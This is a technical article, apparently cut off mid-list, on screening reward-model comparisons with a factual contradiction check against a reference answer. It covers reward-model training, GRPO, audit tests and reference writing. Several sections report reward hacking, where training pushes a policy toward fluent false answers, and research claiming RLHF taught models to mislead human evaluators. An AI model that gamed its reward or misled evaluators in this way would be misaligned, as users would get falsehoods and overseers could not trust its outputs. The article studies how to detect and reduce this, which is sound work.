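# Restricting reward-model comparisons to answers that do not contradict a reference

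## Reward models, reference answers and the restricted comparison

A reward model is a program, usually a fine-tuned language model, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how well people will like the answer. Developers use reward models because asking people to judge every answer a language model produces in training would cost far too much. But people who compare answers respond to fluency and detail as well as truth, and a reward model learns all of this from their choices, so it can score a well-written false answer above a plain true one.

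One remedy is to screen candidate answers against a reference answer, which is a trusted answer to the prompt, before ranking them. A factual verifier (a program or model) decides whether each candidate contradicts the reference, and the reward model's scores rank only the candidates that pass. Several recent methods share this pattern, called restricted comparison here, though they differ in what the verifier checks and in what happens to the answers it rejects. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) observe that existing benchmarks for reward models concentrate on preferences between responses and neglect verification against a ground-truth reference.

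### Five answers about the South Pole

The following example uses invented scores. A user asks who first reached the South Pole, and when. The reference answer is "Roald Amundsen's party, on 14 December 1911". The policy (the language model that developers are training or sampling from) produces five answers.

| Answer | Content | Accuracy | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Amundsen's party and the date, nothing more | Correct | 1.0 |
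| B | The same, with true background on the expedition | Correct | 1.8 |
| C | A fluent account that names Robert Falcon Scott | Wrong | 2.6 |
| D | "An explorer, early last century" | Correct but vague | 0.4 |
| E | Amundsen's party and the date, plus a false claim that the march took thirty days | Wrong in one detail | 2.2 |

The answers rank C, E, B, A, D by score. C and E, the two that contain a falsehood, score higher than the three that don't.

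### How a reward model gets its scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a base model to answer questions. They then create a reward model by fine-tuning a language model, usually a copy of that one, on a dataset of preferences between pieces of text. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to adjust the question-answering model.

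Nobody in the second step needs to write down a score. An annotator sees two answers and marks the better one, and the training procedure has to find numbers that would explain the choices. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that an annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

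$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma$ is the function on the right-hand side above, $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the other's. In the South Pole example, C scores 1.6 higher than A, so the model predicts that about 83% of annotators would choose the account that mentions Scott over the short correct one.

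*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the formula's assumptions about annotators. Each answer has a fixed underlying value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two answers follows a logistic distribution. These assumptions do not require the underlying value to be truth. An annotator who does not know who got to the Pole first must judge mostly by the writing, and if many annotators do this, their shared error will be treated as value in training.

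Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to all five leaves every predicted probability unchanged. For this reason, Sun and colleagues state their results on how well a network recovers the true reward only up to an additive constant. Where annotators compare answers only within a prompt, as is common practice, the loss also allows this constant to differ between prompts. A score of 2.6 on the South Pole question need not mean the same thing as a 2.6 on a chemistry question, and no particular score separates true answers from false ones.

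Developers can still try to separate correct answers from wrong ones by setting a score threshold by hand. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, to test the correctness of 750 answers to 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. With a threshold of 1, the test passed 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. With a threshold of 7, it passed 62.4% of the correct answers and 18.1% of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold lets through fewer wrong answers but rejects more correct ones, which is a good reason to check correctness separately.

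### What the scores do

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy produces N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects which answer is kept. Sun and colleagues argue from this that a reward model that ranks answers correctly is good enough for picking the best one, even if its scores are otherwise distorted. In the example, where N = 5, the system gives the user an answer that says Scott was first.

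Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and there the spacing of the scores matters too. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalises departure from the starting model. Write $\pi$ for the starting model and $\mu$ for a candidate replacement; training looks for the $\mu$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty weighs. (Some papers attach $\beta$ to the penalty directly, so that a large value means the opposite.) Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the exact solution,

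$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

and treat real training as an approximation to it. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels, so the missing zero does no harm here either. A gap between two scores, on the other hand, multiplies the odds between the two answers by $e$ to the power of $\beta$ times that gap.

Suppose the starting model gives each of the five South Pole answers a probability of 20%. At $\beta = 1$ the solution puts 41% on C, 28% on E, 18% on B, 8% on A and 5% on D. At $\beta = 4$ it puts 80% on C and 16% on E, and A falls to about one answer in 750. The share of answers that include a falsehood rises from 40% in the starting model to 97% at $\beta = 4$.

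Dandapanthula and colleagues worked out a case of this kind with a real model. They took trivia questions, had the user state a belief in a wrong answer, and scored the replies with a judge they had prompted to reward agreement with the user. The model was initially wrong on 3.1% of the questions. Tilting it towards the judge's scores at $\beta = 4$ raised the error to 37.7%. Because they made the judge biased on purpose and computed the result from the formula above, the figure does not estimate the effect of an ordinary reward model. It does show how much a wrong preference can raise the error rate when bad answers were rare at the start.

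This is called reward hacking, where the proxy reward, here the reward model's score, goes up while what the developers wanted goes down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies the precondition as a misspecified proxy, meaning one that does not preserve the true objective's ordering. A single inverted pair, such as C ranked above A, is enough to make a proxy misspecified.

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect, so that training can tell whether a given answer did better or worse than that. GRPO dispenses with the second network and lets the answers serve as each other's baseline. For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), the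 reward model scores them, and the procedure computes for each answer

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Each answer's value is called its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a KL penalty again limits how far the model drifts. *DeepSeekMath* argues that the method suits reward models because they are also trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

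The five scores in the example have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. C therefore gets an advantage of +1.25, E +0.75, B +0.25, A −0.75 and D −1.5. Training would push the policy away from the short correct answer because of the other answers in its group. The formula also creates a problem for any scheme that uses a yes-or-no verifier. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Tao and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for using a reward model alongside the verifier.

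### Entailed, neutral and contradictory

A claim can stand in three relations to a reference. The reference entails the claim if the claim must be true whenever the reference is. The claim contradicts the reference if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise, the claim is neutral. Systems that check claims against retrieved evidence use a similar division. For instance, *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a model to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

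*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a checklist of verified facts and marks each item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. "Missing" there means that the answer left something out, whereas "neutral" here means that it added something. A verifier that checks only from reference to answer will catch omissions but miss additions, which are where E goes wrong.

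An answer usually makes several claims, so labelling the whole answer requires a rule for combining them. The natural rule is that an answer is contradictory if any of its claims contradicts the reference, entailed if the reference entails all of them, and neutral otherwise. A is entailed, and so is D, given the background knowledge that Amundsen was an explorer and that 1911 was early in the last century. C is contradictory, because only one party can have been first and Scott was not in Amundsen's. B and E are neutral, because the reference contains nothing about the background in B or the length of the march in E. The reference therefore cannot be used to tell the true addition from the false one.

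Many existing checks require an answer to match the reference. The verification prompt in *Libra* (2025) treats the reference as authoritative and passes an answer only if its final answer has essentially the same meaning. That works for mathematics, where the final answer is a number or a formula and the rest is the steps leading to it. On the South Pole question, the prompt would reject D for being vague but pass E, because E's name and date are right and the prompt checks only those.

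A contradiction test is less demanding because it rejects only answers that contradict the reference. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) built a reward this way in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their verifier compares a whole response with passages retrieved from the web and returns 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward. They intended this because they wanted the model to abstain when it lacked the knowledge. Similarly, the judge's rubric in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) gives the lowest score on a five-point scale to answers that contradict the reference, and a high score to answers whose uncertainty is in line with it. D should score well under both the verifier and the rubric.

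A third option is to accept only answers that the reference entails. This would reject E, and B with it. True answers to open questions nearly always contain more than a short reference does, and much of their use to a reader comes from what they add, so the case for the looser test is strong. However, the looser test doesn't check claims that the reference leaves open. Chen and colleagues leave less unchecked because they compare answers with passages from up to ten web pages per prompt instead of with a single sentence, and a page on Amundsen's expedition might well give the length of the march.

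### The accepted set and the kinds of pair

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines a reward model that maps a prompt and an answer to a real number, and a verifier that maps them to 0 or 1. It calls an answer accepted for a prompt $x$ when the verifier returns 1, and the accepted set $S(x)$ contains those answers. Under the contradiction test, $S(x)$ in the example is {A, B, D, E}.

That paper counts an answer as correct if the verifier accepts it. This definition is harmless with a sound mathematical checker, but not necessarily with a factual verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides accepted answers into those that are correct and those the verifier accepted by mistake. A, B and D are correct. E was accepted by mistake, which is a false acceptance. The opposite error, rejecting a correct answer, is a false rejection.

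The restricted comparison ranks $y$ above $y'$ when $y$ is in $S(x)$ and $y'$ is not, or when both are in $S(x)$ and $r(x,y) > r(x,y')$. Five answers make ten pairs. In six of them, both answers are in $S(x)$, and the other four pair C, which is not in $S(x)$, with an answer that is.

When the verifier accepts both answers, the reward model's scores determine their order. The verifier gives A, B and D the same verdict, but most readers would want B or A and few would want D, and the scores rank them in that order. A scheme without a reward model has to leave many such pairs unranked. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions on a fixed hierarchy of criteria (whether the model attempted an answer, then faithfulness, correctness and completeness). It prefers the answer that does better on the first criterion where the two differ,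 and discards ties. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 yielded a preference.

When the verifier accepts only one answer, that answer ranks higher regardless of the scores. D, at 0.4, goes above C, at 2.6, and would still do so if C scored 26. This rule assumes that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, an assumption that *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) makes explicit in its own tests. That seems right when the choice is between Scott and Amundsen, but it is less obvious for small errors. An answer that named Amundsen but got the date wrong by one day would also contradict the reference, so the rule would place it below "an explorer, early last century", which tells the user almost nothing.

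A graded check would soften this. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), which combines reward models with correctness checks, includes a prompt that has a model score two answers from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy. But if developers simply add a factuality score to a preference score, enough fluency can make up for a falsehood, which is the problem the restriction was meant to solve. Tao and colleagues report that naively blending a verifier's output with reward-model scores also tended to destabilise training.

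When the verifier rejects both answers, the restricted comparison does not rank them. If the policy had also produced an answer that credited Ernest Shackleton, the reward model would have scored it above or below C, mostly according to which false account read better. Training on the difference in scores would teach the policy to write false accounts that read better.

HERO, a method from Tao and colleagues, is the nearest relative of the restricted comparison, but it also grades rejected answers. It sorts answers with a verifier and rescales the reward-model scores separately within each group, in a band around 1 for accepted answers and around 0 for rejected ones. In mathematics there is a good argument for this, since a rejected solution may contain mostly sound steps, or may be correct in a format that the checker failed to parse, and on the hardest problems the rejected answers may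 be the only ones to learn from. The argument is weaker for questions of plain fact, where a reward model has less to assess than it does in a proof. Still, if rejected answers are left unranked, a prompt gives no training signal when the policy never produces an acceptable answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) comes closer to this stricter approach with a judging instruction in which the judge must eliminate answers with major factual errors and compare the rest on how well they follow the instructions and fit the domain.

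Under the rule, the five answers rank E, B, A, D, C, so best-of-five now returns E. E correctly says that Amundsen's party was first and gives the right date, but it also describes a thirty-day march that never happened. The check has removed the worst error but missed this smaller one, and B, the best of the five answers, is still second.

The verifier cannot help with this, since it gives B and E the same verdict. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* makes the general point that, when training uses the verifier's output alone, moving probability from correct answers to wrongly accepted ones at a fixed rate of acceptance leaves the reward unchanged. In a restricted comparison, the reward model decides between B and E, and in this example it favours E because the detail that makes E false also makes it score well. In the earlier calculation with $\beta = 4$, excluding C altogether and sharing out its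 probability among the rest in proportion raises B's share of the policy's answers from 3% to 17%, and E's from 16% to 83%.

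## Testing whether a reward model prefers false answers

A factual check is worth adding if the reward model often prefers false answers to true ones but ranks true answers well against each other. A developer can measure both before building the check, using a few hundred prompts with reference answers and some human labelling.

### One correct answer against one incorrect

For the first test, the developer samples several answers to each prompt from the policy, and labellers mark each answer correct or incorrect. The developer then draws one correct and one incorrect answer at random from each prompt that has both, and scores them with the reward model. The inversion rate is the share of these pairs in which the incorrect answer scores higher. A reward model that scored at random would invert half of them. The South Pole answers make six possible pairs (A, B and D against C and E), and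 the invented reward model inverts all six.

This test is easier for a reward model than the threshold test that Tao and colleagues ran, which put answers to different problems on a single scale. Drawing only one pair per prompt matters because pairs from the same prompt share answers and tend to repeat the same mistake. Prompts on which the policy never produced a correct answer yield no pair, but they should be counted separately, since no ranking method can find a correct answer there.

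With $n$ pairs and an observed inversion rate $\hat p$, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With 400 pairs and a measured rate of 20%, the margin of error is about ±4 points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 16% and 24%. With 100 pairs the margin is ±8 points, and reducing it to ±2 takes about 1,600 pairs.

Adding more pairs does not correct labelling mistakes. If labellers swap the correct and incorrect answers in 5% of pairs, a true inversion rate of 20% would be measured as 23%, which is tolerable, but a true rate of 2% would be measured as nearly 7%. Mistakes on that scale are easy to make. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people independently labelled 300 claims from model answers and agreed on 78%. A second labeller is therefore worth using, at least for the inverted pairs.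 Labellers also need instructions to ignore the influences that mislead reward models. The judging instructions in *Reward Auditor* (2025) are a useful template, and list tone, formatting, language, length and the order of the answers as things to ignore.

The answers should come from the policy because a reward model's accuracy on one source of text poorly predicts its accuracy on another. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a standard reward model on Skywork, a public preference dataset. The model agreed with the labels on 92.6% of held-out Skywork pairs, but on only 71.7% and 61.9% of pairs from two other datasets. Some of that drop reflects noisier labels, since a model trained on the hardest of the three datasets reached only 72.2% there, but that was still ten points higher than the Skywork-trained model.

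### Two correct answers

The second test uses pairs in which both answers are correct. Labellers choose the more useful answer or mark the two as equally good, and the developer counts how often the reward model agrees with their choices. If the verifier accepts both answers, the restricted comparison leaves the ranking to the reward model, so a reward model that does badly on this test will still rank correct answers badly after the check has removed every false one.

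Random scores would agree with the labellers half the time. The realistic upper limit is the rate at which two labellers agree with each other, which may be well below 100%. A third useful figure is how often the labellers chose the longer answer. If they did so in 65% of pairs and the reward model agrees with them in 66%, it may be measuring little more than length. The South Pole reward model puts B, A and D in a sensible order, so it passes this test, although it failed the first one completely.

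### RewardBench 2

A developer who has no labelled answers yet can start with public results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, 475 of them for factuality. Each factuality prompt comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The reward model is correct if it scores the accurate answer highest, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

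Malik and colleagues collected answers from some models prompted normally and from others given a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) telling them to slip in subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each completed set of four, and the researchers discarded the sets on which it disagreed with GPT-4o, about 30%. People only spot-checked the labels.

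Reward models scored lowest on items whose wrong answers all contained natural errors. Malik and colleagues infer that reward models are good at detecting induced errors, probably because errors written on request often look odd. In their example about cricket, one rejected answer mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which is easy to doubt even with little knowledge of the game. A natural error is one that a language model generated without being asked to, so a reward model built from a similar language model may also rate it as plausible. The published subset mixes the two kinds, 213 natural to 269 induced, because using only natural errors would have left too few items. Discarding the disputed sets probably also removed some of the hardest cases. For both reasons, a reward model will probably do worse on a policy's own mistakes than its benchmark score suggests.

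A separate subset, Ties, has 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score depends on whether the reward model rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct answers. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would train the policy to say "red" every time. The same comparison is useful for pairs in the second test that labellers marked as equally good, where a large score gap is a warning sign.

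LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a language model used as a judge, has the highest factuality score in the paper's table, 87.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average over all six areas, 84.1%, and scores 84.6% on factuality. The systems in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, which covers 188 models and systems, still lists the benchmark as unsaturated.

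However, some of the remaining errors are faults in the benchmark. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged items where stronger models were less likely to agree with the official label. These included 37 of the 380 RewardBench 2 factuality items they examined. A GPT-5.4 judge, used in place of full human review, classified about 81% of the flagged items across all the benchmarks as mislabelled or having no clear best answer. If that proportion holds for the factuality items, about 8% of them are unsound, and a score of 87% is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

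The same method raised doubts about the Skywork model. On the preference benchmarks, its choices matched 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have included the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because Skywork has not released the training data.

Accuracy on ordinary preference data is a weak substitute for these tests. Nikulkov trained standard reward models of several sizes on the Skywork dataset and tested them on held-out preference pairs and RewardBench 2.

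| Starting model | Held-out preference pairs | RewardBench 2 factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 59.8% |

Guessing scores 50% in the first column and 25% in the second, but this difference in format explains only part of the gap. If the comparisons were independent, a model that won 90.3% of them would beat all three wrong answers about 74% of the time, but the Qwen3 8B model scored 40%. Between the 8B and 14B models, preference accuracy rose by three points and factuality by 27.

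A reward model's factuality also depends on its training data. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best one trained on a preference dataset called Tulu scored 75.4% on factuality, while the best one trained on Skywork data scored 62.5%. Replacing the reward model can therefore be an alternative to adding a check.

How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's results depends on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt, and the models' average benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers. Of the benchmark's areas, factuality correlated best. In reinforcement learning, benchmark scores did not reliably predict results when the reward model and the policy came from different families. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9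 on the benchmark, but a Tulu policy trained with it barely improved, from 54.1 to 54.5 on a set of general tasks. A Tulu-based reward model that scored only 49.8 raised the same policy to 60.2. A developer who plans to train the policy should use the benchmark to shortlist reward models, then audit the shortlist on the policy's own answers.

### Does preference training make models less accurate?

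The worry that preference training rewards falsehood owes much to two papers from 2024, and later work has qualified both.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, trained Llama 2 70B in the conventional way, first on human-written answers and then on preference pairs that the model itself had judged. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning loop. The resulting model wrote longer biographies with more false claims. *FLAME* attributes this to a reward that favours long, detailed answers and gives too little weight to accuracy.

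The remedy was to add preference pairs that ranked answers by the share of their facts that were correct, and to use the model's own answers in the first stage for prompts that called for facts. This raised the share of supported facts in biographies by 5.6 points, to 47.9%. The new model also won 51.2% of helpfulness comparisons against the conventionally trained one, so the gain did not appear to reduce helpfulness.

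Amatya and colleagues retrained the FLAME models and confirmed only half of this. Their version reached 54.2% on biographies, above the published figure, but won only 37.7% of the helpfulness comparisons. They had to use different reward models and a different judge because some original components were no longer available and Lin and colleagues had never released others, which may explain some of the difference. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with FLAME and four other factuality methods, and found no substantial improvement over the original model on any of four test sets. They trained with each method only briefly and only once, so larger gains remain possible. Still, a developer can't assume that rewarding factuality will make a model more factual or keep it as helpful.

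A smaller experiment in *FLAME* gives another reason to work with the policy's own answers. When Llama 2 7B could look things up, 55.4% of the facts in its biographies had support, against 39.1% when it could not. Lin and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the looked-up biographies to its own, and the share of supported facts without lookup fell to 23.5%. When they instead trained it to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies, the share rose to 41.6%. They attribute the drop to facts in the looked-up biographies that the model did not know, which taught it to make claims beyond its knowledge.

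The other paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), made a stronger claim. It reported that after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), models answering questions about stories and writing programs became better at convincing human evaluators without getting better at the tasks.

Researchers building on the code later found problems in the story task. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), so the policy usually lacked the passage it needed. The reward model saw only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, not the story. Under those conditions, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. After the researchers switched to a model that could read the full story, gave the story to the reward model too, and had the policy reason before answering, reward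 and accuracy rose together.

They reran only one version of the story task and did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the programming task. When they reintroduced the missing-text defect into their new setup, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so truncation alone does not explain it. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in practice, and that they withheld the story deliberately because real evaluators rarely have time to check a long source. That is true of some evaluators, but the paper had presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these limits, and the story result is now weak evidence about reward models that are given the relevant text. This also suggests a simple precaution for the audit, which is to check that the reward model's input contained the whole prompt and the whole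 answer before attributing an inversion to the model.

### Choosing a remedy

The two tests together point to one of three courses.

| | Ranks correct answers well | Ranks correct answers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Often prefers the incorrect answer** | Add a factual check | Get a better reward model first |
| **Rarely prefers the incorrect answer** | Change neither | Get a better reward model |

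In the top right cell, a check would still remove some false answers, but the reward model would then rank the rest almost at random. A better reward model might fix both problems. If it fixes only the ranking of correct answers, the developer can add the check afterwards.

What counts as "often" depends on the verifier, which makes mistakes of its own. Let $p$ be the inversion rate, $a$ the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts and $b$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If these errors are independent, the restricted comparison puts the incorrect answer first in a share

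$$a\,[(1-b)\,p + b]$$

of pairs, and leaves a share $b(1-a)$ unranked because the verifier rejects both answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. An inversion rate of 20% then falls to about 8%, with 7% of pairs unranked, which is a clear improvement. An inversion rate of 5% falls only to about 4%, again with 7% unranked, and the check is hardly worth running. The real benefit will often be smaller than the formula predicts, because a plausible error that deceives the reward model may deceive the verifier too.

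The developer should also read the inverted pairs and count how many of the false answers contradict the reference. In the South Pole example, only C does, so even a perfect contradiction test would correct only three of the six inversions. Correcting the other three would require a fuller reference answer.

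## Writing the reference answer and the contradiction test

The one-line reference for the South Pole question doesn't say how long the march took, so a contradiction test accepts E. Suppose the developer adds the sentence "The party left its base on the Ross Ice Shelf in October 1911 and reached the Pole after about eight weeks." E's claim of a thirty-day march now contradicts the reference. The accepted set shrinks to {A, B, D}, and best-of-five returns B, the answer most readers would want. The verifier and the reward model are unchanged.

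### Where the reference comes from

The easiest references to obtain are the short answers that come with trivia datasets. The widely used TriviaQA pairs each question with an answer and a list of other names for it. A program can search for these strings without running a model, but they cover only the fact the question asks for, and a long answer contains much more.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, got fuller references by starting with documents and writing questions to fit them. They had a language model read web texts of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and write a question for each one that could be answered from the text alone. For questions that the policy must answer from memory, they took TriviaQA questions and their accompanying search results, and had a model write open-ended versions that the search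 results could fully verify. In their example, a question about who won a Wimbledon final becomes a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname. Only the verifier sees the search results, not the policy. The references cover most of what a good answer would contain, but the method can't supply a reference for a question that a user has already asked.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* builds its checklist of verified facts from the starting model's own answers. It samples eight answers to each prompt, splits them into claims, compares each claim with ten Wikipedia passages and keeps the claims that the passages support. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this left about 38 claims per prompt, and 11 after duplicates and unimportant items were removed. Training then rewards only facts that the model could already state. This should avoid the problem found by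 Lin and colleagues, where training on looked-up biographies led a model to make claims beyond its knowledge. But a fact that the starting model never produced can't enter the checklist, however important it is.

A developer who writes references by hand should write full statements. If the reference for "Name a color of the rainbow" is just "red", a verifier may treat "green" as a contradiction. Explicitly ruling out likely wrong answers also helps. If the reference includes that Scott's party arrived in January 1912, the verifier no longer has to infer that Scott was not first. The developer should leave out details on which good sources disagree, because including them would make the test reject sound answers that follow a different source.

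### Three acceptance rules

The developer also has to decide how an answer must relate to the reference in order to pass. All three rules in the table reject C, but they differ on the other answers.

| An answer passes if | Accepted with the short reference | Accepted with the fuller reference |
|---|---|---|
| No claim contradicts the reference | A, B, D, E | A, B, D |
| The reference supports every claim | A, D | A, D |
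| Its final answer matches the reference | A, B, E | A, B, E |

With the fuller reference, the contradiction rule rejects E, correcting its one mistake. The support rule will keep rejecting B until the reference covers all of B's background. The matching rule's verdicts don't change, because it compares only the name and the date.

D passes the support rule only if the verifier may use some general knowledge. Wang and colleagues' verifier prompt forbids this by requiring a supporting excerpt for each factual sentence and telling the model to mark the sentence unsupported if it can't find a clear one. D would therefore fail unless the reference described Amundsen as an explorer.

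A reference that leaves out relevant information makes the contradiction rule too lenient and the support rule too strict. A developer who can't tell how complete the references are won't know whether the errors come from accepting too many answers or rejecting too many.

Matching works best when answers are short and uniform. *Libra* points out that matching needs a carefully annotated reference and a fixed output format, so that a program can find the final answer. Simple matching rules were enough to label answers to AIME competition problems, but for MATH-500 problems, *Libra*'s researchers used a reasoning model and human annotators. Most questions that call for a paragraph of prose have no final answer to extract.

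For a restricted comparison, the contradiction rule with a fuller reference is usually the best choice. The reward model can still rank a vague answer low after the rule has accepted it, but it can't recover a good answer that the rule has rejected. The support rule is better for questions about a supplied document, where adding anything from outside the document is a fault. A developer who wants to exclude D can require an answer both to contain the name and to contradict nothing in the reference. With the fuller reference, that rule would accept A and B.

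### Whole answers or separate claims

A verifier can check an answer as a whole or claim by claim. Chen and colleagues used a whole-answer verifier and compared it mainly with VeriScore, which extracts each checkable claim, retrieves evidence for it and calculates the share of claims that the evidence supports. Training was two to four times as fast with the whole-answer verifier, depending on answer length.

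Claims have to be rewritten so that a verifier can check each one separately. The extraction prompt that Chen and colleagues used splits joined facts, replaces pronouns with names, and leaves out opinions and advice. For example, "It took thirty days" has to become "Amundsen's march to the Pole took thirty days", because the original doesn't identify what to search for. Checking claims separately shows the developer which claim failed, which helps in finding gaps in the references. But small error rates add up over a long answer. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, an answer with 20 sound claims has a 33% chance of failing.

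Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the developer has to decide whether to check the reasoning too. When Wang and colleagues checked every claim in the reasoning, results improved on questions about a supplied document but got worse on LongFact, a set of open factual prompts. They suspect that the verifier treated tentative steps as final claims. Such a verifier would mark a model wrong for considering Scott, even if the model then ruled him out. The team settled on having the policy summarise its reasoning and checking the summary. Checking only the final answer is simpler and did about as well in most of their long-form tests, so it is a sensible default.

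### An inference classifier or a prompted language model

Sorting claims into entailed, neutral and contradictory is a standard task called natural language inference. Small classifiers trained for it run quickly and can share a machine with the policy. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models with several factuality rewards, two of which rely on such classifiers. One is FSPO, which scores each sentence of the reasoning with a classifier called HHEM-2.1 and applies a threshold of 0.5. A single threshold creates only two groups, so neutral claims are grouped with either the entailed claims or the contradictory ones. If they are grouped with the contradictory ones, the developer has accidentally built a test for support instead of contradiction. Running the test on a few dozen true claims that the reference doesn't mention is enough to check for this.

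A prompted language model is slower, but it can read the question alongside the answer and follow written rules. Chen and colleagues' prompt lists what the verifier should accept, including paraphrase, reasonable inference, incomplete answers and background that the evidence does not contradict. It also lists the errors that count, such as wrong dates, names, quantities, causes and attributions. A developer can change these rules without retraining the model.

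The choice of judge model also matters. In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues got worse results with Gemini-Flash than with GPT-OSS-120B, which they found stricter. Fan and colleagues give three false claims that GPT-4o-mini accepted, including a ZIP code with one wrong digit. They suggest that a judge relying on its own memory may have some of the same gaps as the policy, because both models learned from similar text. Supplying a reference reduces this problem as long as it covers the claim.

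### A yes-or-no verdict or a fraction

Suppose C makes nine true claims about the race to the Pole and one false claim, that Scott got there first. If its score were the fraction of claims that are true, C would get 0.9, and adding ten more true claims would raise that to 0.95. A yes-or-no verdict gives C zero however many true claims it adds. This verdict is also harsh, because it gives zero to a long biography with one wrong date.

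A restricted comparison needs a yes-or-no verdict, because an answer is either in the accepted set or not. A developer can turn a fractional score into a verdict by setting a threshold, but any threshold below 1 lets a long enough answer include a falsehood. Chen and colleagues used their method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), to test whether a yes-or-no verdict is also the better training signal.

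### Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward

The procedure has five steps, and the first two take place before training.

1. GPT-4.1 selects prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, keeping those whose recorded replies contain checkable facts.
2. For each prompt, a program searches Google with the recorded reply as the query and stores up to ten web pages. It drops prompts that yield fewer than three.
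3. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
4. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the answer and the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it finds none.
5. GRPO updates the policy, with a KL penalty.

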